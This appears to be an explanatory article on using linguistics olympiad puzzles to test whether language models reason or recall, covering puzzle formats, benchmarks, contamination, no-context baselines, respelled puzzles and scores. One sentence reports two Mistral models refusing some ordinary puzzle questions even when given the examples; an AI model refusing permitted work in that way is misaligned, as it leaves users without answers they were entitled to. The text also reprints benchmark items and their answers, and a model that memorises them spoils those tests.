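# Using puzzles in unseen and extinct languages to separate reasoning from memorisation

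## What is a linguistics olympiad puzzle, and why give one to a language model?

A linguistics olympiad is a school competition in analysing unfamiliar languages. Contestants get a little material, usually a few translated sentences, in a language they have almost certainly never met. They work out how the language is built, then translate new sentences into or out of it. Researchers now give the same puzzles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous collections of text. Such a model can answer many ordinary exam questions from memory. It should have memorised far less about Yélî Dnye, a language of one island in Papua New Guinea, so a correct translation into Yélî Dnye looks like evidence that the model worked out the grammar. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a model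 from Anthropic, earned a gold-medal score on the 2026 international problems. How much such a score shows about reasoning depends on how the puzzles work and what else a model could have used to answer them.

### A worked puzzle

Here is a very small puzzle in a made-up language.

| Made-up language | English |
|---|---|
| mika suto | the dog sleeps |
| mikari suto | the dogs sleep |
| mika belo | the dog eats |
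| lanu belo | the bird eats |

The task is to translate "the birds sleep".

1. Matching. "Mika suto" and "mika belo" share *mika*, and their translations share "the dog", so *mika* probably means "the dog". That leaves *suto* for sleeping and *belo* for eating.
2. Substitution. "Lanu belo" has *lanu* where "mika belo" has *mika*, and the English has a bird where it had a dog. So *lanu* is "the bird".
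3. Segmentation. "Mikari suto" differs from "mika suto" only by *-ri*, and the translations differ only in the number of dogs. *Mikari* therefore splits into two morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word: the stem *mika* and a plural ending *-ri*.
4. Agreement. English changes "sleeps" to "sleep" when there are several dogs. The made-up language keeps *suto*, so its verb ignores number.
5. Word order. In all four sentences the noun comes before the verb.
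6. Generalisation. No example shows *lanu* in the plural. The solver has to suppose that *-ri* does for birds what it does for dogs, which gives *lanuri*, and then *lanuri suto*.

The last step most clearly shows the inductive reasoning that researchers hope to measure. Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from examples, here the grammar behind the given sentences, and it always goes somewhat beyond the evidence. *Mikari* could be an exception, like "oxen" next to "boxes" in English. Or the vowel of the ending could adapt to the vowels of the stem, as it does in some languages, and then the plural of *lanu* might be *lanuru*. The four sentences don't rule out either possibility.

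A competition would reject this puzzle for that reason. *Rosetta Stone Linguistic Problems* (Bozhanov and Derzhanski, 2013) is a puzzle-writing guide by two setters for the international contest. It sets a minimum of two examples for even a simple phenomenon, and more for the main one. The made-up puzzle has only one plural, so a careful setter would add another, preferably of a noun ending in *-u*.

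### Self-sufficiency

A puzzle must be self-sufficient, meaning that it can be solved from the data it gives, with no knowledge of the language. Bozhanov and Derzhanski let the solver rely only on what a secondary school normally teaches. They also require that the data permit just one plausible explanation. Setters call a wrong rule that happens to fit all the data a "parasitic solution". An early draft of a puzzle on Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, had one. The puzzle was about a sentence construction whose use depends on the meaning of the object, but a solver could equally well conclude from the draft that the construction appeared whenever the verb began with a vowel. The setters ruled this out by adding one sentence in which the verb began with a consonant.

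The questions must require forms, or combinations of forms, that are not in the data, so that solvers cannot find the answer by simple analogy with a given sentence.

Most of the UK Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO) puzzles in one recent study give solvers enough information to answer the questions, but little extra. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) examined what happens when one example is removed from each of 53 puzzles, which have 16 examples on average. In 46 of them, there was at least one example whose removal took away a word that some question needed. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word *hoti* ("is") occurs in only one sentence, and two questions depend on it. The count treats every word as an indivisible unit, so it probably overstates the effect in languages where a solver can rebuild a missing word from its parts.

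The puzzles are also more regular than the languages they come from. *The Linguistics Olympiads* (Neacşu, 2026) describes a puzzle on the verbs of Yimas, a language spoken in Papua New Guinea. The published grammar takes more than 35 pages to explain how these verbs mark their subjects and objects. The puzzle leaves out singular "you", and "I" and "we" as subjects, and the remaining pattern is regular enough to deduce from fewer than 25 examples. A solver therefore works out a simplified grammar that fits the puzzle but may only partly fit the language.

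### The main formats

Setters call the language a puzzle is about Problemese and the language the puzzle is written in Solverese. A Rosetta Stone puzzle gives sentences in Problemese paired with their translations and asks for new translations. The made-up puzzle above is one. Rosetta Stone puzzles make up 45% of UKLO's output, according to Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, who reprint a real one from 2018 on Gilbertese, the language of Kiribati. Its ten sentences include these:

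| Gilbertese | English |
|---|---|
| E nakonako te aiine | A woman is walking |
| A tekateka irarikin te auti aiine | Women are sitting next to the house |
| A takaakaro inanon te titooa ataei | Children are playing in the store |
| Ko tekateka ŋkoe ningaabong | You will sit tomorrow |

One question asks for "Women will play tomorrow", and the answer is *A takaakaro aiine ningaabong*. The word *aiine* means both "woman" and "women", so a solver looking for a plural ending won't find one. The plural is marked by leaving out *te* and by starting the sentence with *A* instead of the *E* used for a single woman. Only the word for "tomorrow" shows that the sentence is about the future. The English sentence gives the meaning, but solvers can't use its grammar as a template. Bozhanov and Derzhanski note that even experts sometimes make the mistake of treating the puzzle's language ("Problemese")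 as a code for the solver's own ("Solverese"). Contestants averaged 34% on this puzzle at UKLO's Foundation level and 59% at Intermediate, according to UKLO's *Past problems*, a table of every problem the contest has set since 2010.

A match-up puzzle, which the international contest calls "chaos and order", gives sentences and their translations in scrambled order for the solver to pair. Match-up puzzles account for another 28% of UKLO puzzles. Majmudar and colleagues reprint one with six Polish sentences that can be solved by counting words. "Saw" occurs in three of the English sentences, and "neighbour" in two of those three. Three Polish sentences contain *zobaczył* or *zobaczyła*, and two of these also contain *sąsiada*. One of the two begins with *Alicja*, so it must be "Alice saw the neighbour", and the rest follow. Bozhanov and Derzhanski are unenthusiastic about scrambling for its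 own sake, because they regard the unscrambling as a technical chore that adds difficulty but no linguistics.

The remaining formats provide less translation or none. In a pattern puzzle, as UKLO's *More Information* defines it, the data are words or sets of word forms that follow some regularity, and the solver supplies further forms or identifies the ones that don't belong. A monolingual puzzle gives text in Problemese with at most a word or two translated, so the solver needs another starting point, such as arithmetic. If a puzzle in another made-up language stated that *ta* plus *ta* is *mo* and that *ta* times *ta* is also *mo*, then, leaving zero aside, *ta* would have to be two and *mo* four.

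UKLO classifies number puzzles by subject because number words can appear in any of the formats, although people often think of these puzzles as a format too. Its example is Dutch, where *zevenentwintig* is 27 and *zevenenvijftig* is 57, which shows that the units come before the tens. Number puzzles can be very hard. In 2019, UKLO's Advanced entrants averaged 6% on a monolingual number puzzle on Gumatj, an Australian language.

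### From a workbook to an international contest

The genre grew out of university teaching. Sánchez and colleagues trace the idea to a workbook that the American linguist Henry Allan Gleason published in 1955, and its first formal statement to the Russian linguist Andrey Zaliznjak in 1963. Zaliznjak complained that existing exercises used the students' own language or well-known European ones, so a teacher could not tell whether a good answer came from understanding linguistic method or from knowing the language. AI researchers repeated this complaint sixty years later. Zaliznjak preferred languages the students had never met, so the setter had to put every necessary fact into the problem itself, which is why the puzzles are self-sufficient.

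Two years later Alfred Zhurinsky, then a fifth-year linguistics student, started the first olympiad for secondary schools in Moscow, under the guidance of the mathematician Vladimir Uspensky. Bulgaria has held regular contests since 1982. Winners from the two countries began to compete in each other's events, which led to the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL). According to the IOL's *History*, six countries sent 33 contestants to the first one, at Borovets in Bulgaria in 2003, and 46 countries and territories sent 255 to Bucharest in 2026. The Association for Computational Linguistics noted in its *2016Q3 Reports* (2016) that the national contests behind the IOL reached about 40,000 students a year by 2016.

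At the IOL, each contestant works alone on five problems for six hours, and national teams of four also work together on one longer problem. Contestants normally have to explain the rules they found as well as give the answers, and some of the points are for the explanation. At least two jurors mark each solution independently.

Setters favour small languages to keep the contests fair. Neacşu points out that each of the five languages in the 2024 individual contest had fewer than 2,000 speakers, and that one of them, Yanyuwa in Australia, had three fluent speakers left. During the pandemic, students sat national contests at home without close supervision and could look things up, so organisers took more interest in languages with few resources online.

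### The argument for the method

The case for using these puzzles as a test of a language model runs like this.

1. The model knows nothing about the language beyond what the puzzle gives.
2. The puzzle gives enough to answer every question.
3. The answers do not stand anywhere in the puzzle, so copying will not produce them.
4. Therefore a model that answers correctly has inferred the rules from the examples and applied them.

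Self-sufficiency establishes that a solver *can* get the answer from the data, not that a particular solver did, though some papers come close to resting their whole argument on it. A wrong answer is informative because missing information cannot explain it, but a correct answer is informative only if the model had no other way to get it. That depends on the claim that the model does not know the language. *Linguini* (2024), a test drawn from IOL problems, claims only that the model lacks outside information about the language "in most cases".

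Sánchez and colleagues give another reason to use this test. Most work on reasoning in language models uses mathematics and programming problems, which supply the rules the solver reasons with, whereas in a linguistic puzzle the solver must first discover the rules. This contrast is a little too neat, because a hard mathematical problem can also require the solver to find the right way to set it up. But it is fair enough for exam-style questions, and many problems outside exams do begin with finding out what the rules are.

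### How the argument can fail

A model can get a puzzle right without inducing anything if it has memorised it. Memorisation here means answering from earlier exposure to the same puzzle or its solution. This is possible because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in sources it can consult. Contamination does not prove memorisation, because a model can be trained on a page and retain nothing useful from it. But models have plenty of opportunity to memorise, because UKLO, the IOL and the North American contest all put their old puzzles online with solutions for students to practise on. Only puzzles that nobody has yet released rule out memorisation completely.

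The model may also know the language. Prior language knowledge is what a model learned in training about the puzzle's language or its relatives, as distinct from the puzzle itself. Setters choose languages that a teenager in the host country is unlikely to speak, but a model trained on a large part of the web can easily have learned them. UKLO has set puzzles on Italian, Dutch, Swedish and Polish. A model that reads Polish can pair the six sentences above without counting anything. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) raises the possibility that o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which did best on well-known languages, was just translating rather than solving the puzzles.

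Knowing a related language may be enough to solve a puzzle. In 2015 UKLO set one on the numbers of Karelian, which is so close to Finnish that a Finn would recognise most of them at sight. Bozhanov and Derzhanski warn that, for human contestants, guessing at a language's grammar from its family is as likely to mislead as to help. But a model that knows many words of a sister language is better placed than a student who has only a vague idea of what such languages tend to be like.

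Solvers can also earn marks by guessing. Six sentences and six translations can be paired in 720 ways, so a random guess rarely gets a whole match-up puzzle right. But a random pairing gets one item right on average, however long the list, which is 17% on a list of six if each item is marked separately. Names like *Alicja* and *Piotr* make guessing easier because a solver can recognise them in both the sentence and its translation. In translation questions, a solver can guess by stringing together words from the examples.

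One might detect some of this by removing "lanu belo" from the made-up puzzle, which leaves three sentences with no word for "bird". A solver who still writes *lanuri suto* must have got *lanu* from somewhere else. Majmudar and Filatova made similar cuts to real UKLO puzzles, and the three models they tried often still answered correctly, although they had been instructed to abstain when the information was insufficient.

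### Low-resource, extinct, invented and unseen

A low-resource language has little digital text for a model to learn from, but a model may still have seen some. Papers in this field nevertheless tend to use "low-resource", "extinct" and "unseen" almost interchangeably. All five languages of the 2026 IOL count as low-resource, yet Sánchez and colleagues found documents labelled as two of them, Central Alaskan Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, in public collections of web text. There was less than a megabyte for each language, or at most about two novels' worth. All five languages also have short articles about them in the English Wikipedia.

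An extinct language has no native speakers left, but it can still have a large written record. A model's training data will include a vast amount of Latin, together with grammars, dictionaries and centuries of commentary. Old English is also well documented, while Oscan, a neighbour of early Latin, survives mainly in inscriptions. UKLO has used Old English, Oscan, Phoenician and Coptic, and files such puzzles under "Classical", a label for languages mostly spoken a thousand years ago or more. Extinct languages are rarer at international level. Neacşu mentions Luwian, from ancient Anatolia, and Book Pahlavi, from Persia, and both puzzles were about the writing system.

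Invented languages vary just as widely in how much has been written in them. In 2012 UKLO set one puzzle on Esperanto, which has a literature and its own Wikipedia edition, and another on Arcturan, which was invented for a competition problem.

The argument depends on the language being unseen by the particular model being tested. Where a language is spoken and how many people speak it are not enough to establish this. For most leading models, nobody outside the company can check, because the training data are secret. A language invented after a model's training has ended is safely unseen by that model, as long as it is not a thinly disguised version of a known one. Once the puzzle goes online, it may end up in the training data of later models.

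An unseen puzzle may also use a language that has appeared in earlier puzzles. The fifth problem at the 2026 IOL was about Komnzo, a language spoken by about 250 people in New Guinea. No model could have been trained on that problem beforehand. But Komnzo had already featured in a UKLO puzzle in 2023 and at the IOL in 2024, so it was not entirely new to any person or model that had seen those puzzles. UKLO seldom repeats a language. Majmudar and colleagues counted 206 languages in 235 of its puzzles, and 186 of those languages occur only once.

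### Two automatic scores

People mark the answers at the IOL. Most tests of language models have too many answers for people to mark, so they rely on automatic scores, two of which are common.

Exact match credits only a fully correct answer. For "the birds sleep", *lanuri suto* scores 1. *Lanu suto*, with the right noun and the right verb but no plural, scores 0, the same as a blank. A correct answer in the wrong format also scores 0, unless the scoring program corrects the format first.

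The other score, chrF, gives partial credit for shared strings of characters. The usual version compares the answer with the correct one in runs of one letter, two letters and so on up to six, ignoring spaces. For each length it works out what share of the answer's runs also occur in the correct version (precision) and what share of the correct version's runs occur in the answer (recall). It averages each of these over the six lengths, to give P and R, and combines them as

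chrF = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight than precision. Multiplying by 100 puts the result on a scale up to 100.

All eight letters of the answer *lanu suto* occur in the correct version, *lanuri suto*, which has ten, so single-letter precision is 1 and recall is 0.8. Six of the answer's seven pairs of adjacent letters are among the nine in the correct version. No run of five or more letters matches. Average precision (P) is 0.49 and average recall (R) is 0.38, which gives a chrF of about 39.

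Suppose a model copies a line from the puzzle and answers *mikari suto*, "the dogs sleep". This answer has the wrong animal and shows no sign of inference, but its chrF is about 45. It scores higher than the answer that identified the bird because it happens to share the long run *risuto* with the correct answer. Sánchez and colleagues expect chrF to overrate answers for this sort of reason, and exact match to underrate them, since a formatting slip or a small error in one ending reduces the score to zero. They report the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), which is low unless both are reasonably high.

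## Which tests have been built from these puzzles, and how do they guard against leaked answers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Five benchmarks of olympiad-style puzzles come up repeatedly in this field. *PuzzLing Machines* (Şahin, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2020) contains puzzles from the IOL and more than a dozen national contests. Three more benchmarks appeared in 2024. Nathan Chi and colleagues wrote new puzzles in the olympiad style for *modeLing*, Andrew Bean and colleagues took the puzzles for *LingOly* from UKLO, and *Linguini* uses puzzles from the IOL. *IOLBENCH* (Goyal and Dan, 2025) also uses puzzles from the IOL archive. The sizes below for *modeLing* and *LingOly* come from *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025), which reused puzzles from both.

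| Test | Source of the puzzles | Size | Languages | Formats | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PuzzLing Machines* | IOL and national contests | 96 puzzles, 752 questions | 81 | Rosetta Stone, some of them converted from match-up | Exact match, chrF, BLEU, CharacTER |
| *modeLing* | Newly written | 48 puzzles, 272 questions | 19 | Rosetta Stone | Exact match |
| *LingOly* | UKLO | 90 puzzles, 1,133 questions | 94 | Rosetta Stone, match-up, pattern, monolingual and two others | Exact match, with and without the example data |
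| *Linguini* | IOL, 2003–2023 | 160 problems, 894 questions | 75 | Translation, matching, filling blanks, converting numbers | Exact match, chrF |
| *IOLBENCH* | IOL, 2004–2023 | 1,250 questions, 52 of them with images | Not reported | Short answers, long answers, explanations | String matching, BLEU, a model as judge, expert marking |

The sizes are hard to compare because the papers define "problem" differently. *Linguini* counts each group of questions separately, so the 2012 IOL problem on Basque appears as three. This is why the table lists 160 problems, although the 20 IOL contests in those years had only about 120, at six each. Goyal and Dan count each question as a problem, whereas *LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts 90 whole problems in the same test. The two IOL benchmarks also draw on nearly the same archive, so a model's results on them are not independent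 evidence.

BLEU gives partial credit for whole words and short sequences of words that an answer shares with the correct one. CharacTER is based on the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other. Şahin and colleagues tried nine scores and kept the four that overlapped least. They regard exact match as the most meaningful because the answers are short and a well-made puzzle has only one correct answer. *LingOly* uses exact match because its makers found no reliable way to automate the partial credit that UKLO's markers give.

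### Turning a puzzle into a question for a model

Olympiad papers are mostly PDFs laid out for people, and benchmarks leave out some of their content. Şahin and colleagues discarded puzzles with pictorial scripts. They also simplified the match-up puzzles by using the official solutions to pair the scrambled sentences, so the model only has to do the translation questions that follow. *LingOly* leaves out puzzles that need images, non-Latin scripts or open-ended answers. Of the five tests, only *IOLBENCH* requires explanations, in 31 questions that an expert marks by hand.

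Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reprint a *modeLing* puzzle on Rapa Nui, the Polynesian language of Easter Island. Its nine examples include these:

| English | Rapa Nui |
|---|---|
| We see you | tike'a tātou koe |
| I see you | tike'a au koe |
| The person hits me | pu'a taŋata au |
| We bite the bone | ŋau tātou ivi |
| We hit the bird | pu'a tātou manu |

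The task is to translate "The bird bites you". The first two lines differ only in *tātou* and *au*, so these must be "we" and "I", and *koe* must be "you" or "see". The third line ends with *au* for "me", which suggests that the word order is verb, subject, object, and that pronouns have the same form as subjects and objects. So *koe* is "you", *ŋau* is "bite" and *manu* is "the bird". *Manu* was an object in the example but is the subject here, so it moves to the middle, giving *ŋau manu koe*.

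Choudhary and colleagues reproduce several of the prompts used to give models these puzzles. One prompt from *modeLing* names the puzzle's language, such as Rapa Nui, and describes it as "a never-seen-before foreign language". It asks the model to use only the information in the example phrases, then gives all the example pairs and one question. A longer version first demonstrates the reasoning with a solved Spanish puzzle, in which *ventana roja* means "red window". Because the prompt names the language, a model that already knows something about Rapa Nui could still use that knowledge.

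*IOLBENCH*'s prompt does even less to stop models from using outside knowledge. Goyal and Dan write that the models had to solve each problem using only the information provided, but the template they print contains no such restriction. It describes the model as a linguistics expert with deep knowledge of historical linguistics, among other things, and invites it to apply what it knows.

Asking a model a contest puzzle's questions one at a time can also deprive it of information that every human contestant had. Şahin and colleagues point out that a sentence given for translation into English in one question may contain a word needed to answer another.

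### Choosing obscure languages

All five tests rely to some extent on languages that a model is unlikely to have learned. This was a reasonable precaution for *PuzzLing Machines* in 2020, because several of the translation systems that Şahin and colleagues tested learned only from the example pairs in the puzzles and could not have picked up the language or the answers elsewhere. Chatbots are trained on much of the web, so they are far more likely to have seen the answers to these public puzzles.

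The languages are not always obscure, either. *PuzzLing Machines* includes Danish, Polish and Turkish, and *Linguini* includes Turkish, Catalan and Yoruba. Goyal and Dan describe their puzzles as a "clean room" for evaluating reasoning, but their examples use Persian, Ancient Greek and the surnames of an Icelandic family, where a model probably already knows that *-dóttir* means "daughter".

A benchmark that used only languages unknown to a model would prevent it from translating from prior knowledge of the language, but the model could still have memorised the puzzles. For example, the IOL has set a problem on Ubykh, a Caucasian language whose last fully proficient native speaker died in 1992. Ubykh is among the languages least likely to appear in ordinary web text, but even a model that had seen no other Ubykh may have read the problem and its solution in the IOL's online archive.

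Public solutions are almost unavoidable in a benchmark built from past papers, because its makers need an answer key. Şahin and colleagues took their puzzles from a public database and excluded any that had no expert solution. In effect, they selected the puzzles whose answers were easiest to leak. *PuzzLing Machines*, *LingOly*, *Linguini* and *IOLBENCH* each put a further copy online, with the contents of the PDFs converted into files that a program can read.

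This problem persists in recent proposals. In *Evaluating Systematic Linguistic Reasoning in Large Language Models via Linguistics Olympiad Problems*, Stefanova and Georgiev (2026) aim to prevent memorisation by favouring low-resource, extinct or isolated languages, such as Nivkh, Burushaski and Sumerian. But they also admit only problems with publicly available solutions, so that others can check the results. Models may have seen those solutions in training, which defeats much of the purpose of choosing such languages. They plan to reserve recent problems for evaluation, but this only helps with models trained before those problems came out.

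### Writing new puzzles

Chi and colleagues wrote all 48 *modeLing* puzzles themselves instead of taking any from past papers. A model trained before the puzzles were released in March 2024 could not have memorised the answers, unless a puzzle happened to overlap with an older exercise. This protection needs no statistical correction and does not depend on the language being obscure.

Even a new puzzle may use a language that a model already knows, or a close relative of one. The Rapa Nui question was new in 2024, but most of its vocabulary is close to that of Māori, the Polynesian language of New Zealand. Māori has *ngau* for "bite", *manu* for "bird" and *koe* for "you", and it also puts the verb first. The *ŋ* in the puzzle is the sound that Māori spells *ng*. A model that has learned some Māori could therefore write the answer, or something very close to it, with little use of the examples.

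This protection also weakens over time, because *modeLing* is public and later models may have been trained on it. *modeLing* reported no sign of leakage for OpenAI's models up to GPT-4, but that result covers only models from early 2024, not the ones people test now. To maintain this defence, researchers have to continue writing new puzzles or keep the puzzles private.

New puzzles also lack the testing that contest puzzles get. Choudhary and colleagues solved all 48 by hand before using them and changed ten. One question on Kalam, a language of Papua New Guinea, required a word for "slowly" that was nowhere in the data. An answer in Bangime, from Mali, had an ending that no example showed. A question on Mapudungun, spoken in Chile and Argentina, asked for a phrase that the examples had already translated, so they changed the animal in the question to prevent copying. These repairs were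 small, but faulty questions can understate a good solver's ability or give credit for copying.

The puzzles are also easier than those in the contests. Four-fifths of *modeLing* concerns the order of nouns and adjectives or the order of words in a sentence. Such puzzles are quicker to write than ones about a verb system with interacting prefixes, for example, and a high score on them supports a narrower conclusion.

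### Subtracting a no-context score

*LingOly* uses old UKLO puzzles with public solutions, so its makers tried to measure the damage instead of preventing it. They put the questions to each model twice, once with the full puzzle and once with the example data removed. The second run is a no-context test. Whatever the model gets right in that run must come from memory, knowledge of the language or guessing. *LingOly* reports the improvement over this baseline:

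improvement = score with the data − score without the data

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions with the data and 15 without, the improvement is 45 points.

This catches the most obvious cases where the model has memorised the answer or already speaks the language, and it removes some lucky guesses. But the 45 points are an imperfect measure of reasoning, because the model might also have been able to work out the other 15 answers from the data, and the subtraction gives it no credit for those.

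The subtraction can also miss knowledge that only becomes useful once the model sees the examples. A model might know little Rapa Nui but recognise *manu* and *ika* ("fish") in the examples as Polynesian words, and rely on Māori grammar for the rest. It would fail without the examples, so all of its success with them would count as improvement. The subtraction may miss memorisation too, because a model that has read a puzzle with its solution may need to see the puzzle before it can recall the answers.

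The result also depends on how readily the model guesses. A model that declines to answer without the data scores zero on that run, even if it has memorised the answers. This is a realistic worry, since Ramji and Ramji found in 2024 that two models from the French company Mistral refused some *modeLing* questions even when given the examples.

Other researchers use the no-context test to remove suspect puzzles. Choudhary and colleagues ran it on the Rosetta Stone puzzles in *modeLing* and *LingOly*, inspected the responses by hand, and dropped 7 of 48 from the first and 22 of 45 from the second. *LingOly* could be expected to lose more, since it includes better-documented languages such as Nepali and its puzzles are on UKLO's website. Dropping a whole puzzle is cruder than subtracting a score, but it removes languages that the model has partly learned. However, the screening depends on the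 models used. A model released later may have learned some of the remaining languages, and Choudhary and colleagues warn that it may also have trained on the puzzles.

A model can get a few answers right without being shown the data even if the puzzles have not leaked. Ramji and Ramji checked whether such answers clustered by language, since several in one language would be suspicious. The few they found in *modeLing* were each in a different language, so they attributed them to something other than leakage. That seems fair, although a model could still have known one or two words in each language.

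### Disguising the language

A tester can also try to stop the model from recognising the language. The mildest way is to delete the language's name, its family and where people speak it. Olympiad organisers already do this to make cheating harder. The model then can't use the name to recall what it knows, but it can still recognise a language such as Turkish from the words in the puzzle.

Obfuscation goes further by consistently respelling the language to hide its identity while keeping its rules. Suppose that in a made-up language *mika suto* means "the dog sleeps" and *mikari suto* means "the dogs sleep". If the consonants *m*, *k*, *r*, *s* and *t* are replaced with *t*, *v*, *d*, *n* and *g* respectively, and the vowels *i*, *a*, *u* and *o* with *o*, *e*, *i* and *u*, the sentences become *tove nigu* and *tovedo nigu*. A solver can still identify the plural ending, which has changed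 from *-ri* to *-do*, but a model that had memorised *mikari suto* would get no credit for giving it as the answer.

The replacement letters cannot always be arbitrary. Suppose an ending is *-d* after *b* and *g* but *-t* after *p* and *k*. A contestant can notice that *b* and *g* use the voice while *p* and *k* do not, and predict the ending after a new consonant. Shuffling the consonants at random removes this pattern, so the contestant can't make the prediction. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses separate respelling rules for each of 82 UKLO puzzles.

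*Linguini* includes a simpler experiment of this kind. It takes 16 problems that the best model handled well and converts their Latin letters into Cyrillic, Greek, Georgian and Armenian ones, using standard conversion tables and leaving unusual letters unchanged. This changes how the text looks, but a model that has read Turkish names in Cyrillic may still read it easily. One of the 16 problems was about Georgian, so converting it into Georgian letters puts the language in its usual script and makes it easier to recognise.

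A good respelling blocks direct translation and the recall of exact answers, but it leaves the English half of the puzzle visible. A solver who knows the Gilbertese puzzle might recognise its English sentences about women sitting next to the house and children playing in the store, and recall that the plural drops *te*, however the Gilbertese is spelled. A consistent respelling is also a cipher, and the translations show what the coded text means. A strong enough model could conceivably work out that the language is Finnish and then use its knowledge of Finnish. That would take some reasoning, but not the kind the puzzle is supposed to test.

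### Using problems before publication

The most direct way to rule out memorisation is to test models on a contest's problems before anyone publishes them. Khouja and colleagues did this with five problems from UKLO's 2025 contest, and Sánchez and colleagues did it with the 2026 IOL. In the IOL-AI Challenge, members of the jury and problem committee uploaded the problems to a private store themselves. The entrants' programs ran on machines without network access, so they could not look anything up or send the questions out.

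This method works even for companies that keep their training data secret, because nobody has to inspect the data. Its advantage over *modeLing* is that the puzzles have gone through a contest's own checks and can be as hard as the setters like. However, the setters must cooperate and trust the testers not to spoil the contest.

However, the supply is small. The five individual problems at the 2026 IOL contain 14 tasks, compared with 160 in *Linguini*, so one unusually easy or difficult problem can noticeably shift the result. Each set can also be used only once, so testing next year's models requires next year's problems.

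A model could also already know something of a puzzle's language, as with the Komnzo problem at the 2026 IOL, so Khouja and colleagues respelled their five unpublished problems. Because the problems are unpublished, a model has no solution to remember, and the respelling makes it hard to use what it knows of the language. It can still draw on general patterns across languages, such as that many put the verb first or mark the plural with an ending, but so can a contestant who has practised on past papers.

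## How much of a model's score comes from already knowing the language?

When Khouja and colleagues respelled the languages in 82 UKLO puzzles to hide which languages they were, the best models' scores fell from about 59% to 48%. That average drop of 11 points is a reasonable first estimate of how much these models gained from prior language knowledge and memorised puzzles together, but the effect varied widely between languages. The models lost 59 points on puzzles about Japanese and Finnish, while on a few puzzles about less well-known languages they scored higher on some respelled versions than on the original. The respelling also seems to make the puzzles a little harder for people who know none of the languages, so some of the drop may not come from losing the benefit of prior knowledge.

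### How the puzzles are disguised

Khouja and colleagues took the puzzles from *LingOly* and removed details that could identify the language but did not help to solve the puzzle. They replaced the language's name with "Language X" and cut remarks about where people speak it. For each puzzle, they then wrote rules by hand specifying which letters could replace which, and a program randomly chose up to six of the respellings these rules allowed. Including the originals, *LingOly-TOO* has 6,995 question-answer pairs, of which 5,990 are respelled.

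The rules are necessary because many puzzles depend on how the letters sound. One of the 82 is about the Turkish ending that means "without". It has four forms, and the last vowel of the word it attaches to determines which one to use.

| Last vowel of the word | Ending | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | *evsiz*, "without a home" |
| o or u | -suz | *tuzsuz*, "without salt" |
| ö or ü | -süz | *sütsüz*, "without milk" |
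| a or ı | -sız | *parasız*, "without money" |

The vowels form pairs because speakers make them in similar ways. Speakers pronounce *e* and *i* with the tongue forward and the lips unrounded, *ö* and *ü* with the tongue forward and the lips rounded, *a* and *ı* with the tongue back and the lips unrounded, and *o* and *u* with the tongue back and the lips rounded. The vowel in the ending matches the last vowel of the word in both tongue position and lip rounding.

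A respelling could turn *e* and *i* into *o* and *u*, *o* and *u* into *ö* and *ü*, *ö* and *ü* into *a* and *ı*, and *a* and *ı* into *e* and *i*, while keeping the consonants the same. Then *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz*, *tuzsuz* becomes *tüzsüz*, *sütsüz* becomes *sıtsız* and *parasız* becomes *peresiz*. The ending still has *u* after *o* and *i* after *e*, so a solver can find the rule by the same steps as before.

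A respelling that splits the pairs removes the pattern behind the rule. Suppose that *e* became *a* and *ö* became *o*, with the other six replacements as before. *Evsiz* would become *avsuz*, and the ending would have *u* after both *a* and *u*, but *ı* after both *o* and *ı*. A solver who had seen the ending only after *u* would have no reason to expect the same form after *a*, and would probably expect it, wrongly, after *o*. The solver could still memorise which form follows each vowel if the examples covered all eight. Khouja and colleagues therefore swap only whole pairs.

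Some puzzles restrict the choice of letters much more. In a puzzle on Somali verbs, one form ends in *-ay* and another in *-tay*, and the *t* changes after certain consonants. For example, *l* and *t* together become *sh*, and *t* becomes *d* after throaty consonants such as *q* and *x*. Under the rules for this puzzle, *t*, *d*, *dh* and *sh* stay the same, and the throaty consonants can replace only one another.

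Khouja and colleagues also kept borrowed words that help solvers get started. In a puzzle on Taa, a language of southern Africa, they kept *bòkòsè* because many UKLO contestants began by guessing that it meant "box". They also kept the names of people, gods and sacred places. A disguised puzzle can therefore contain small pieces of the real language, and a capable model might recognise the language from them. General knowledge about languages also remains useful. The disguised Turkish puzzle still has vowels that match in tongue and lip position, a pattern that is easier to spot for a model that has read about such systems.

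### The original and disguised scores

Each question in a puzzle has one or more parts. Khouja and colleagues count a part as correct only if the answer matches exactly, because partial credit can reward copying. They calculate the scores in three steps.

1. For each question, take the share of parts that the model answered correctly.
2. Average these shares over the questions in the puzzle.
3. Average the results over the 82 puzzles.

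The original score uses the undisguised puzzles. The disguised score uses the respelled ones and also averages over the versions of each question. Every puzzle counts equally, and so does every question within it. If a puzzle has two questions, and a model gets both parts of one right and four of the eight parts of the other, it scores 75% on the puzzle, although it got only six of the ten parts right.

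GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the highest score on the disguised puzzles, 48%. It scored 81% on those from UKLO's easiest level, but at most 31% on those from the hardest. Khouja and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning "remain[s] an open challenge", but their conclusion is about models from 2024 and 2025. *The IOL-AI Challenge* reports that proprietary models have since caught up on new IOL problems.

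The gap does not depend on a few unlucky respellings. Khouja and colleagues built 500 mixed tests, each with one version of every puzzle, drawn at random from the original and its respelled versions. Scores on the all-original test were consistently near the top of the resulting range.

The score on disguised puzzles also rises when a model reasons more, as a measure of reasoning should. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30% on these puzzles when it answered directly and 44% when it could write out its reasoning first. It knows the same languages either way, so the extra 14 points must come from working on the puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini improved more, from 13% at its low reasoning setting to 31% at its high one. But some of that rise is less informative, because at the low setting the model returned nothing for 1,208 of the 6,995 pairs, where its reasoning had exceeded the length limit.

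### Larger losses on well-known languages

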